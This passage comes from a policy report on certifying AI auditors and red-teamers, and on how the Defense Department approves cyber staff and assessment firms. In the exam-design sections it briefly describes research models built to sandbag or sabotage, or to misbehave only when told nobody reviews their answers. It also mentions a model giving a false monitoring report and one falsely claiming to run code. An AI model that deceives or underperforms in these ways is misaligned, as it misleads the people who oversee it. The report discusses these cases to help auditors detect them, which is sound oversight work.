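As in the passphrase exercise, the bracket gives the number of outcomes, in this case those in which the person finds seven or more flaws. The same method works when the chances of finding and missing a flaw are unequal. Someone who has an 80 percent chance of finding each flaw passes 88 percent of the time.

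| Rule | Passes if they find 80% of flaws | Passes if they find 50% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed models, pass at 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 20 flawed models, pass at 14 | 91% | 6% |
| 10 flawed models, then 10 more for borderline candidates | 91% | 9% |

Doubling the number of models barely helps good candidates, but it keeps out about two-thirds of the weak ones who would have passed by luck. The design in the last row achieves most of this with less testing. Candidates who find eight or more flaws in the first batch pass, and those who find five or fewer fail. Only those who find six or seven, about three in ten, take the second batch, and they need 14 flaws in total to pass.

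These calculations assume that the flaws are equally hard to find and that missing one doesn't make a candidate more likely to miss another. In practice, someone who doesn't know how to detect sandbagging will miss every model that does it. Twenty variants of one flaw would measure little more than a single flaw, so examiners should vary both the behaviours and how they plant them.

Including clean models makes the test harder to pass by guessing. Suppose the examiner adds 10 clean models to the first batch and allows at most two false alarms. A candidate who flags every model now fails. One who tosses a coin for each model has a 17 percent chance of enough detections and a 5 percent chance of few enough false alarms, so passes about once in 100 tries. Flagging more or fewer models at random hardly improves those odds.

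The rule also makes good candidates less likely to pass. Someone who finds 80 percent of flaws and wrongly reports flaws in 10 percent of clean models passes 82 percent of the time, down from 88 percent without the rule. If they wrongly report flaws in 20 percent of clean models, they pass 60 percent of the time.

An alternative is to reduce the score for each false alarm. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that the organizers scaled each team's total by its accuracy. In a simple version, a candidate with eight correct accusations and eight wrong ones would keep half of her 8 points and score 4, while someone with six correct and none wrong would score 6.

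### What the test would cost

The time needed for each model could vary widely. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent up to 48 person-hours per model over both phases and still failed, while Treutlein and colleagues' researcher needed less than half an hour per model to find flaws that nobody had tried to hide. At the slower rate, a 20-model exam would take one person about half a working year. An exam for individuals therefore needs flaws that a competent person can find in about two hours.

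The estimate below assumes that rate, with 10 flawed and 10 clean models. It also assumes that everyone's time is worth $100 an hour, that each model costs $5,000 to build and check, and that 100 candidates take the exam before the examiner replaces the models.

| Item | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|
| Building 20 models, shared among 100 candidates | $1,000 |
| 40 hours of the candidate's time | $4,000 |
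| Computing | $500 |
| Two markers, four hours each | $800 |
| Total | $6,300 |

Giving every candidate 10 more flawed models would raise the total to about $9,450. If only borderline candidates took the second batch, the average would be about $7,600. The candidate's time is the largest cost, which is another reason to put a cheap written exam first.

At this price, the exam suits people who will lead tests of advanced models. Junior team members could do a few of the tasks as part of their training.

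### Whether candidates may use AI tools

Banning AI tools would make the exam less like the job, but allowing them changes what it measures. In the hacking contest described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), most AI teams outperformed most human teams, and the best AI team finished in the top 5 percent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in another contest, 64 percent of participants who said they had little contest expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved intermediate to high scores. Of those who said they had neither kind of expertise, 85 percent completed at most one task.

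An agent that found 58 percent of flaws, the best rate on AuditBench, would alone pass an exam with 10 models and a pass mark of 7 a third of the time. A candidate who only forwarded the agent's answers would do equally well. With 20 models and a pass mark of 14, the agent would still pass about one time in five.

The examiner could instead run the agent beforehand and give every candidate its report and the conversations behind it. Candidates would earn marks for correcting the report and finding what it missed, so the task would measure what they add to the agent's work. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations the agent rated most concerning. The examiner would have to rerun the agent whenever a better model came out, because the task might no longer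 need human judgment.

All candidates should use the same tools, on the examiner's computers, with a log of what they do. Otherwise, people who can afford better models will get better marks.

### Secrecy and retesting

AuditBench and the sandbagging models are public, so candidates can practise on them, but an exam can't reuse them. An examiner could keep a bank of 60 flawed models and draw 10 at random for each candidate. Two candidates would then share fewer than two flaws on average, so one who had taken the exam could not tell the other much about theirs. If candidates suddenly start finding a particular flaw much more often, it has probably leaked.

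Examiners can also vary the details of the test models so that memorized answers are wrong. For example, one version of a model might secretly favour one country and another version a different country. Examiners should not let candidates take the models away, because copies would soon reach future candidates.

Exam material also goes out of date as models change. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, the attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The organizers hope to run new contests every quarter, which would also be a sensible schedule for replacing part of the exam bank.

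Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a red-teamer's skills go out of date, so any retesting interval is a guess. A full exam every quarter would cost too much, while one every five years would skip several generations of models. A reasonable compromise is a short test each year with five new flawed models and a few clean ones. Five flaws are too few to judge anyone, but the examiner could require 14 detections over the most recent 20 flaws. If someone who used to find 80 percent of flaws fell to 50 percent, their expected total would drop from 16 to 13 within two years, below the pass mark.

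### Testing judgment that has no answer key

Planted flaws can't test whether a red-teamer correctly judges how dangerous a model's answer is, so the examiner can compare the red-teamer's ratings with those of a panel of specialists.

First, the examiner has to check that the specialists agree by more than chance. Suppose two toxicologists rate 100 answers, and each calls 70 of them dangerous. Even if they rated at random, they would agree on about 58, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they actually agree on 85, their agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible, is

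(85 − 58) / (100 − 58) ≈ 0.64

That is probably good enough to use the set in an exam. If the figure were near zero, a candidate's mark would depend mostly on which toxicologist the examiner had asked.

Answers that split the panel are still useful, because the examiner can ask candidates to estimate what share of the specialists would call each one dangerous. A candidate who predicts an even split has recognized a hard case, which in real work calls for a second opinion.

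Written reports need a similar check. Two markers should grade each report without knowing how many flaws the candidate found, since that number would probably influence them. The examiner could also give the report to an engineer who has never seen the model and ask the engineer which problem to fix first and why. If the engineer misunderstands the main finding, the report has failed, even if it is well written.

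### How the test could fail

Candidates may find planted flaws more easily than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Planting can also leave clues unrelated to the flaw. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that asking a model about its "surprising beliefs" effectively exposed a planted fact, because of quirks in the documents used to train it. Candidates who learned that trick could pass the exam but fail to find flaws in a real model.

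Planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The models' chat quality was 86 percent of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning was only 47 percent. The damage doesn't always make a flaw easier to find, since one tool for reading a model's internals worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the flaw appears when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its outputs look natural.

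Some planted flaws barely show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. If the same proportion held in a 10-model exam, only five or six flaws could be found by anyone, and a perfect candidate would usually fail if the pass mark were 7.

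Other flaws are real, but candidates cannot detect them with the access they have. Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, along with a clean partner for each. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompting attack, and none distinguished the flawed models from their partners. They could separate them only by retraining a small part of each model on examples of the suspected behaviour, which the flawed models learned faster. If a chat-only exam included such models, candidates' results on them would depend on luck.

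Clean models can also complicate marking, because no model is entirely free of problems. One of the supposedly benign models in Treutlein and colleagues' test gave a clearly false report while monitoring another system. A candidate who reports a problem like that has done good work, so markers should try to reproduce every unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

Flaws that nobody planted would make the exam more realistic. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model, sometimes produces false reports of running code. Candidates may have read about well-known cases, so the best test cases are flaws that developers found and fixed before release. Developers would have to share the faulty versions, which some will resist.

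Nobody seems to have checked whether people who do well on planted flaws also find more natural ones. The OSCP predicted progress in an exercise that closely resembled its own exam, but planted and natural flaws may resemble each other less. An examiner could find out by giving both kinds to the first few hundred candidates, including those who fail. If the two scores are nearly unrelated, the examiner should withdraw the planted-flaw exam, even if employers already ask for it.

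## Deciding whether to require the credential

Employers can make good use of a voluntary test. If a regulator makes the test compulsory, people who never take it can no longer do the work. The Defense Department has required qualifications for its cyber staff for about two decades, but nobody seems to have set up a comparison that could show whether the requirement improves results. Better evidence comes from accounting, midwifery and teaching.

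### How the Defense Department's rules work

8570 matched certificates to a post's category and level, so a personnel office could enforce it without knowing anything about security. But the rule was coarse, since a technician who configured firewalls and one who maintained servers could satisfy it with the same exam.

DOD 8140 starts from the work role. It requires a *foundational* qualification (a degree, a training course or a certificate) and a *residential* qualification, which people earn on the job, according to *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a briefing from the office of the department's chief information officer. Staff must also complete 20 hours of professional development a year. In March 2026 the department accepted 61 commercial certificates and 214 government-owned courses, and more than 3,500 colleges and universities could supply the degrees.

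Parts of the department can waive the requirement for six months if operations or staffing make it impractical, and members of the armed forces may get longer. Whoever grants a waiver must record the reason and a plan for fixing the problem.

The department's AI Test and Evaluation Specialists and AI Risk and Ethics Specialists have until 15 February 2028 to earn the foundational qualification, and its Red Team Specialists have until 15 February 2027. Illinois's first audit year starts on 1 January 2028, so the state will have to decide whether to require the credential before it can see how well the federal rule for AI staff works.

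### What the change concedes about certificates

Under 8140, the department accepts courses and degrees as well as certificates, conceding that people can learn the necessary material without a certificate. It added the residential half because knowing the material isn't enough. The department still sees some use in certificates, though, since its list of them has grown from 13 in 2005 to 61.

It has had to work out which certificates suit which roles. According to Isnor, it retired an AI tool in July 2025 and turned to human experts. They spent eight weeks matching 21 certificates to 11 cybersecurity roles, then began a longer review of 37 certificates for 10 IT roles. Such a review can match an exam to a job but, like a certifier's standard-setting study, can't show whether people who pass do the job better.

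The foundational requirement is loose in places. DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) explains that any qualification accepted for an IT or cybersecurity role also satisfies the requirement for every support role, at every level. A programme manager can therefore qualify with a system administrator's certificate. This spares people an introductory course they may not need, but the certificate is very little evidence of how well they manage programmes.

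The new policy also drops 8570's certificate requirement for privileged access, although parts of the department can add their own requirements. An AI framework would do better to keep a rule for privileged access, because someone who handles a developer's unreleased model can do serious damage on the first day, whatever their job title.

The policy may become stricter in other respects. The August 2025 bulletin proposed to stop accepting experience as an alternative foundational qualification, at the end of 2027 for cybersecurity staff and a year later for IT and support staff. People who had learned on the job would also need a degree, a course or a certificate.

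The department knows least about the residential half, which should be the more informative one. For early 2026, it asked only whether each cybersecurity staff member had qualified on the job. It planned to publish a guide and a tool for these assessments later that year and had not yet decided what to measure in 2027. An AI framework that copied 8140 would need a standard for sign-off from the start, or supervisors would apply their own.

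### Compliance, skill and security

Requiring a credential can raise compliance without improving skill, and skilled defenders can still lose to better attackers. Claims about compliance, skill and security outcomes therefore need separate evidence.

Even compliance has been hard to measure. The department's first report under 8140, in February 2025, covered only cybersecurity staff, who make up about 10 percent of its cyber workforce. The 2026 report was to cover about 90 percent. Isnor's briefing describes this progress but doesn't give the number of people who had qualified. Neither report was to cover contractors, the closest match to outside AI auditors.

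The job codes were unreliable too. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Department of Defense Recruitment and Retention* (2021) found that the department's components had not coded all their civilian cyber positions correctly, and that every component reviewed except the Army lacked a process for checking the codes. The public version withholds the error rates. Under 8140 these codes determine which qualification a person needs, so someone with the wrong code can comply fully by earning a qualification meant for a different job.

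GAO found similar gaps in more basic requirements. In 2020, GAO reported that six of the 16 components it examined could not identify which users had missed their required cyber awareness training. Nextgov's *GAO* (2022) describes a later review of about 2,900 systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. The department required every system to meet all the security requirements, but implementation generally ranged from 70 to 90 percent. These figures cover ordinary users and systems, so they don't show how many specialists held the certificates that 8570 required.

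The best evidence on skill comes from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E, for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation). Since fiscal 2003, it has run a programme in which red teams attack military networks during exercises. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 reports that red teams struggled to disrupt missions when well-trained people actively defended a network built on Zero Trust ideas, which assume that an intruder is already inside. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 reports that local defenders with better training and more resources tended to be more capable. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E found that some new security equipment brought no significant benefit because the Pentagon installed it before training the operators.

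These findings are good evidence for training but much weaker evidence about certificates. DOT&E distinguished defenders by their training and resources, not by the exams they had passed, and the better-trained teams also had more money. In fiscal 2021, more than 15 years after the 8570 manual, DOT&E still listed inadequate training of cyber defenders among the problems it found in the field.

Security improved in some respects. Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reports that red teams were finding it harder to break into the department's networks, but that DOT&E did not think the defences were improving faster than the attackers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reviewed a decade of exercises and found that defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats. In at least two commands, red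 teams could not break in or move around even after being given access to the network. But exercises rarely imitated the most advanced attackers, so DOT&E had little data on them. A year later, it found that most commands defended the edge of their networks well, but red teams that got inside generally succeeded.

The most recent figures look better, but the difference may be due to chance or to the fact that DOT&E examines different systems each year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 of 12 military systems as survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Most of the failures came from vulnerability to cyberattack. If the true rate were still 30 percent, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one year in eight.

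None of this shows whether 8570 helped. The department applied the mandate across its workforce, so there was no similar group of defenders without it to compare. Meanwhile, it bought new tools, changed its network design and ran more exercises. DOT&E's own explanation is that every assessment ends with recommendations, and commands almost always do better next time. Inspections were also frequent, and DoD OIG (2023) summarized 133 oversight reports on the department's cybersecurity from just two years.

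### Using the deadlines to test the mandate

The department could still find out more, because it is introducing the 8140 requirement in stages.

| Group | Deadline for the foundational qualification |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity staff | February 2025 |
| IT and support staff | February 2026 |
| Cyber effects staff, who include Red Team Specialists | February 2027 |
| Data, AI and software engineering staff | February 2028 |

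Researchers can compare a group that has reached its deadline with one that hasn't. Suppose that IT staff and software engineers both made 10 serious errors per 100 tasks in a standard exercise in 2025. In 2027, IT staff make 7 and software engineers make 9. The IT staff have improved by 3 errors, but the software engineers have improved by 1 without having to qualify, perhaps because everyone has better tools. The estimated effect of the requirement is the difference between the two changes:

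(10 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 2

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the requirement. Researchers can partly check this by measuring both groups several times before the first deadline to see whether they were already changing at the same rate. The method also accounts for changes that affect both groups equally. For example, the department introduced compulsory Zero Trust training for all personnel in January 2026. The subtraction would remove the training's effect if both groups learned about as much from it.

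Two deadlines have passed, but the department's annual reports record qualifications, not performance, and DOT&E's exercises only measure whole commands. Researchers could still use the two sets of records together. If the requirement works, exercise results should have improved more at commands that had many unqualified cybersecurity staff in 2024 than at those where nearly everyone had already qualified. Researchers might even be able to make the same comparison for 8570 if they knew how quickly each command certified its staff, because DOT&E was already assessing exercises when the original directive came out in August 2004.

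The AI deadline allows a cleaner test. In early 2027, the department could give its AI Test and Evaluation Specialists an exercise with planted flaws, then randomly choose half of the units and require them to qualify by August 2027. The other units would keep the February 2028 deadline and serve as the comparison group. Everyone would repeat the exercise, with new flaws, just before the February deadline. Waivers can't replace random selection, because the units that ask for them are probably already short of staff and would do worse for that reason.

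DOT&E, the obvious office to run the exercises, has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to cut staff and any functions that the law did not require. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the initial cut removed more than half the office, which had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

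### What happened when accountants had to study longer

American states license certified public accountants, who sign audits of company accounts. Over several decades, states raised the education required for a license to 150 semester hours, about a year more than an ordinary bachelor's degree. Because they did so at different times, economists could estimate the rule's effects by comparing states that had adopted it with states that had not.

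*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession and deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the rule were no better by the available measures. They left public accounting at similar rates to those who qualified without it, and their writing was about as good. Barrios concludes that the higher requirement restricted supply and did little to improve quality.

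Those measures reflect the quality of audits only indirectly. An accountant can write clearly and stay in the job for years but still miss a fraud, so the study doesn't prove that the extra year had no effect on audits. But it does put the burden of proof on people who favour such rules, because the extra year had a definite cost and nobody has shown a comparable benefit.

Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, used the same staggered adoption of the rule and found that entry fell further among minority candidates than among others. An extra year of college costs tuition and a year's wages, so such a requirement can select for family money as well as ability.

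Accountancy is now relaxing the rule. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants* describes new routes to the licence that let people substitute experience for some of the college credits. The Defense Department's proposal, by contrast, would stop accepting experience. Experience is an uncertain guide to skill in security work, but the evidence for degrees and written certificates is not much better.

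### Where entry requirements helped

Other licensing rules have done better. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Economists who compared them found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives then had little or no formal training, and families could hardly judge their competence in advance. Even a modest requirement could therefore keep out some dangerous practitioners or teach others basic hygiene.

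A study of American teachers from 1991 to 2007 found a smaller gain from stricter licensing, which raised the lower end of the quality range among secondary-school teachers without a significant loss of quality in poor districts. But the economists judged quality by the selectivity of the college a teacher had attended, and graduates of selective colleges may still teach badly.

Both results suggest that an entry requirement helps most when it removes people who lack the basics. The 150-hour rule could remove fewer such people because accountants already had to pass a demanding exam, and the additional year of study was only loosely connected to auditing skill.

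### Which case AI auditing resembles

Like early midwifery, AI auditing has no entry test, and the public can't tell competent practitioners from incompetent ones. A first, basic requirement could therefore achieve more than the 150-hour rule did. But midwives could learn practices that reliably saved lives, whereas nobody has yet shown that a particular course of study helps AI auditors find more faults.

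The supply of AI auditors looks more like that of accountants, and is probably worse. Many testers taught themselves because there were no courses, and they have other well-paid options. The closest evidence on a small pool of experts comes from military red teams. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2022 that private companies were attracting experienced operators with high salaries and remote work. A year later, it said the teams had lost many of their most skilled people and would need many years to replace them. Certification did not cause those losses, but they show how slowly a small group of experts is replaced.

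If a requirement reduces the number of auditors by 20 percent, those who remain must each find 25 percent more faults to keep the total the same (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). This assumes that the auditors who leave found an average number of faults. The loss could be much larger if the requirement deters a few exceptional testers, like those who dominated the results of Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

The form of the requirement therefore matters a great deal. Requiring a master's degree or five years in auditing would repeat the accountants' mistake, since it would take candidates years and exclude most self-taught testers before anyone had looked at their work. A practical test open to everyone would take about a week. It would exclude people who can't do the work, which seems to be what helped with midwives, and let self-taught testers prove themselves. It would still lose some good people who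 fail through bad luck or are reluctant to take it.

### Four ways to use a credential

A *voluntary* credential does the least harm if the exam turns out to be poor. Self-taught testers can keep working, and the certifier can change the exam without ending anyone's career. But poor auditors can skip the credential, and a developer that wants an undemanding auditor can hire one who lacks it. A voluntary credential suits red-teamers best, because they can also demonstrate their skill by showing clients the attacks that worked.

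Governments could also prefer the credential, without requiring it, when they buy tests and audits. A buyer might score bids out of 100 and give 10 points for certified staff, so an outstanding team without certificates could still win. This would create demand for the exam and produce data on both certified and uncertified teams. It would have little effect on audits that developers buy, unless a regulator set the scoring rules for those too.

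A regulator could make the credential *compulsory for lead auditors*. Illinois already requires the lead auditor to sign the report, so everyone would know whom the rule covered. If ten developers needed audits each year and each team had six members, ten people would have to qualify instead of 60. Specialists in other subjects could join a team without taking an auditing exam. The risk is that a firm might hire a certified lead to sign work that unqualified colleagues had done badly. The exam would therefore have to assess whether candidates notice a bad test or a gap in someone else's evidence.

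Making the credential *compulsory for everyone* would protect against weak team members and would be easy to check. The Defense Department's approach is the closest to this, but the department has a large workforce, trains many of its own people and still needs 61 certificates, 214 courses and a system of waivers. AI auditing has none of this capacity. A universal rule makes sense only for narrow matters where any team member could do great harm, such as handling a model's weights or dangerous answers. A short compulsory course on those procedures would probably be enough.

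For now, a voluntary credential for testers, with some preference for holders in public contracts, seems most sensible. Lead auditors need something more, because Illinois has to decide what counts as "demonstrated competence" before 2028. It could accept either a pass in a practical test or an independent review of the candidate's previous audits, and set an expiry date on the rule so that the state would have to review the evidence before renewing it.

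### A pilot that could settle the matter

To test whether requiring an exam improves audits, a pilot has to account for the capable people who would never take it. Comparing people who passed with people who failed leaves this group out, so it would show only whether the exam predicts performance.

The organizers could recruit 500 people who are willing to do paid testing and audit work, and divide them at random into two pools of 250. People in one pool must pass the practical test before applying for an assignment, while people in the other can apply straight away. Buyers then form 36 teams of three from each pool, using CVs and interviews as they normally would. Because the open pool represents ordinary hiring, comparing the two pools is a fair test of whether the credential adds anything.

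Every team gets 40 hours to examine the same set of models and file of company records, with 20 known faults. Some faults should be naturally occurring or of kinds the exam doesn't cover, so that the pilot doesn't just reward practice at the exam. Markers should not know which pool a team came from.

The main outcome is the share of the 20 faults that each team finds. The organizers should also record:

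- how many false alarms each team reports;
- how many of the real faults a group of engineers repairs after a fixed time with the team's report;
- how many people in the first pool decline the exam or fail it, and how many of those are self-taught;
- how long it takes to fill the teams, and what they charge.

The engineers' repairs show whether a report is clear enough to act on, but not whether a developer would choose to do so.

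The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. Suppose that an average team finds half the faults. With 20 faults, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If real differences in ability add another 10 points, the total is

√(11² + 10²) ≈ 15

The usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the conventional 5 percent significance level, is

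teams per pool ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

| Difference in the share of faults found | Teams per pool |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 16 |
| 10 percentage points | 36 |
| 5 percentage points | 142 |

With 36 teams from each pool, the pilot could detect an improvement from 50 to 60 percent. It would probably miss a smaller improvement, but that small a gain might not justify a compulsory exam. The pools have to be much larger than the teams because some people will drop out. If a third of the first pool declined the exam and a third of the rest failed, a pool of 250 would shrink to about 111, just enough to fill the 108 places.

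At the prices assumed for the practical test, the pilot would cost roughly $2.1 million. About half would pay for the exams and the rest for the teams' work, the faulty models and the marking. Providing realistic company records would be an extra cost. The total is small compared with the cost of imposing a poor requirement on a whole profession, or of relying for years on auditors who can't do the work.

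A third pool, in which only the team leader had to pass the exam, would test the option that looks most promising for Illinois. It would need another 36 teams and add about $0.8 million to the cost. If these teams did as well as the fully certified ones, a regulator would have no reason to make every member take the exam.

The regulator should publish its decision rule before the pilot starts. It might require lead auditors to pass the exam only if certified teams found clearly more faults than uncertified teams without raising more false alarms, and if enough people passed to staff the expected audits. If the difference were too small to distinguish from chance, the credential would stay voluntary.

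Real audits can't replace the pilot. If ten developers needed an audit each year and half of them used certified auditors, it would take about seven years to reach 36 audits in each group. Even then, nobody would know how many faults the auditors had missed. Unlike the pilot, however, real audits can show whether the requirement changes who enters the field. Students and self-taught testers may decide against the career years before they would sit the exam, as some would-be accountants did, so a regulator should count new entrants every year and record how they learned the work.

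## Approving the firms that carry out assessments

A lead auditor who has passed a practical test can still produce a bad audit if she works for a bad firm. Suppose she finds that a developer tested an older version of its model than the one it released. Her firm decides whether that finding stays in the report if the developer objects. It also decides how many days she gets, who reviews her draft and how securely the team stores the developer's files. The firm carries the insurance, answers complaints and keeps the records after she leaves. Her certificate covers none of this, so many regimes approve organizations as well as people.

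Approving only the firm has the opposite weakness, because even a well-run firm can send its least able staff. Someone therefore has to check the accreditor that approves the firms, the firm, the lead assessor and the individual assessment. The Defense Department built a system with these checks to assess its suppliers, and two government watchdogs have examined how it worked.

### How CMMC checks its assessors

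The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme verifies that defense contractors protect the sensitive information the department shares with them. Contractors used to attest to their own compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were applying the security requirements inconsistently, and that the department set up CMMC the following year.

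The programme has three levels. At Level 1, companies assess themselves against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements from a NIST standard, and every three years an outside firm assesses companies that hold the more sensitive defense information. At Level 3, the government's own assessors check 24 further requirements.

The outside firms must meet 12 requirements of their own, which the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) lists. A non-profit called the Cyber AB checks ten of them, under a contract for which the department pays nothing. A firm has to:

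- apply, pay two fees and give an interview about its business and its readiness;
- pass a background check and a review of foreign ownership;
- sign an agreement and a code of conduct;
- show that it has insurance and a process for appeals;
- employ or contract a certified assessor and a certified quality lead, who reviews the assessors' work.

The department checks the other two by running a second background check and assessing the firm's own network against the same 110 requirements the firm will apply to others.

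Apart from the interview, only the requirement for certified staff concerns a firm's ability to assess others. A firm can secure its own network well and still miss weaknesses in a client's. The Cyber AB could test for this by having each firm assess a mock contractor with known faults, but none of the 12 requirements involves such a test. The system relies almost entirely on individuals' certificates to ensure competence, so verifying them matters a great deal.

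A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to train and certify the assessors. In December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, which also sells one of the AI audit certificates, would take over. To lead an outside firm's assessment team, a certified assessor needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The assessor also needs an advanced qualification from the 8140 list, which is part of the department's rules for its own workforce.

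### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's audit covered the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023, and all 11 files had at least one lapse. The 11 firms were not a random sample, so the error rates may not hold for the other 37.

Two firms had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file. The Cyber AB's chief executive suggested the documents had gone missing when the organization changed computer systems in June 2022. Without them, the Cyber AB could not revoke the firms' authorization if they broke the code.

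The Cyber AB had not verified that the quality leads at four firms held the required certificate. Its chief executive said it had not strictly enforced the rule because it didn't think quality leads needed technical skills. Department officials had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but never in writing.

The remaining lapse affected every firm. Seven firms reported that their certified assessor was on staff, and ten said the same about their quality lead. To verify this, the Cyber AB asked for each person's business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. But an address can keep working after its owner leaves, and it doesn't show the person's job.

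The Inspector General's staff also watched government assessors examine the networks of three candidate firms. They agreed with every judgment about one firm and with all but one about each of the other two, which comes to

328 / 330 ≈ 99.4 percent

Yet they thought two of the three firms should have failed, because a firm must meet every requirement to pass. Both disagreements were about closing inactive accounts. One firm had never defined how long an account could stay inactive, and the assessors let this pass because the firm had only two employees. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared ones. The assessors' agency later conceded the first case but disputed the second, arguing that the firm's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

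Small differences in interpretation can therefore reverse an all-or-nothing verdict, even when the requirements are fairly concrete. AI auditors work with much vaguer criteria, so they would probably disagree more often. If they gave a separate opinion on each of a developer's claims, a dispute over one claim would not affect the opinions on the others.

The audit covered how firms got their authorization, not how they assessed contractors. It shows that the department could not have told qualified firms from unqualified ones, but it doesn't show that any of the 11 did poor work. Some of the unverified quality leads may well have had certificates.

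Nobody was effectively checking the Cyber AB either. It sent its authorization records to the department, but officials didn't review them for accuracy. They planned to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies, which the Cyber AB did not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest. The DoD Inspector General objected that meeting the standard would not ensure that each authorization was sound. Renewal every three years repeated only the network assessment, and a firm that lost its certified assessors or its insurance in the meantime did not have to tell the department.

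The department partly agreed with the ten recommendations, but five were still unresolved when the audit came out, including two on verifying employment. It did fix the problem of unqualified reviewers, at least on paper, by requiring in the final CMMC rule that a certified assessor from outside the team review each assessment.

### Whether there were enough assessors

By December 2025, according to GAO, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 firms, and another 28 were somewhere in the queue. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. The department buys from about 200,000 companies, but many of them don't need an outside assessment. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number that need Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Since a certificate lasts three years, the yearly workload would be

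80,000 / 3 ≈ 26,700 assessments

26,700 / 92 ≈ 290 per firm

26,700 / 290 ≈ 92 per lead assessor

In a year of 46 working weeks, each lead would have to finish two assessments a week, each covering 110 requirements.

| Pace of each lead assessor | Assessments a year | Time to assess 80,000 companies once | Leads needed for a three-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a week | 26,680 | 3 years | 290 |
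| One a week | 13,340 | 6 years | 580 |
| One every two weeks | 6,670 | 12 years | 1,160 |

At the slower rates, the first certificates would expire long before the last companies got theirs. Adding junior staff would help only up to a point, because every team needs a lead. Someone entering cybersecurity today could not meet the experience rule before late 2031. That is a long wait to impose for a requirement whose value is uncertain, because experience predicted performance poorly in some of the studies of security work.

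ISI Defense, which sells compliance advice to contractors, thinks the shortage is exaggerated. Its *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in one month but used only 8 percent of that capacity, mainly because contractors weren't ready. Assessors spent the rest of their time on advice and mock assessments. This is believable for a period when few contracts required the certificate, but even at full capacity assessors would complete only about 18,000 assessments a year, two-thirds of what a three-year cycle would need.

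GAO criticized the department for not planning for this. Officials said they had not documented such risks because they did not control private capacity, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

CMMC also tests companies against an outdated version of the NIST standard, the second revision from 2020, although NIST issued a third in May 2024. Once the department adopts a new version, updating the training and exams could take up to another year. A long chain of organizations tends to change slowly because each one has material to revise.

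On 13 July 2026, the department suspended its plan to require outside Level 2 assessments, four months before the requirement was due to start. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published under the department's new name, attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The suspension memorandum also cites "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations. For now, contractors assess themselves and the government assesses a selection of them, which is close to the arrangement that had failed by 2019.

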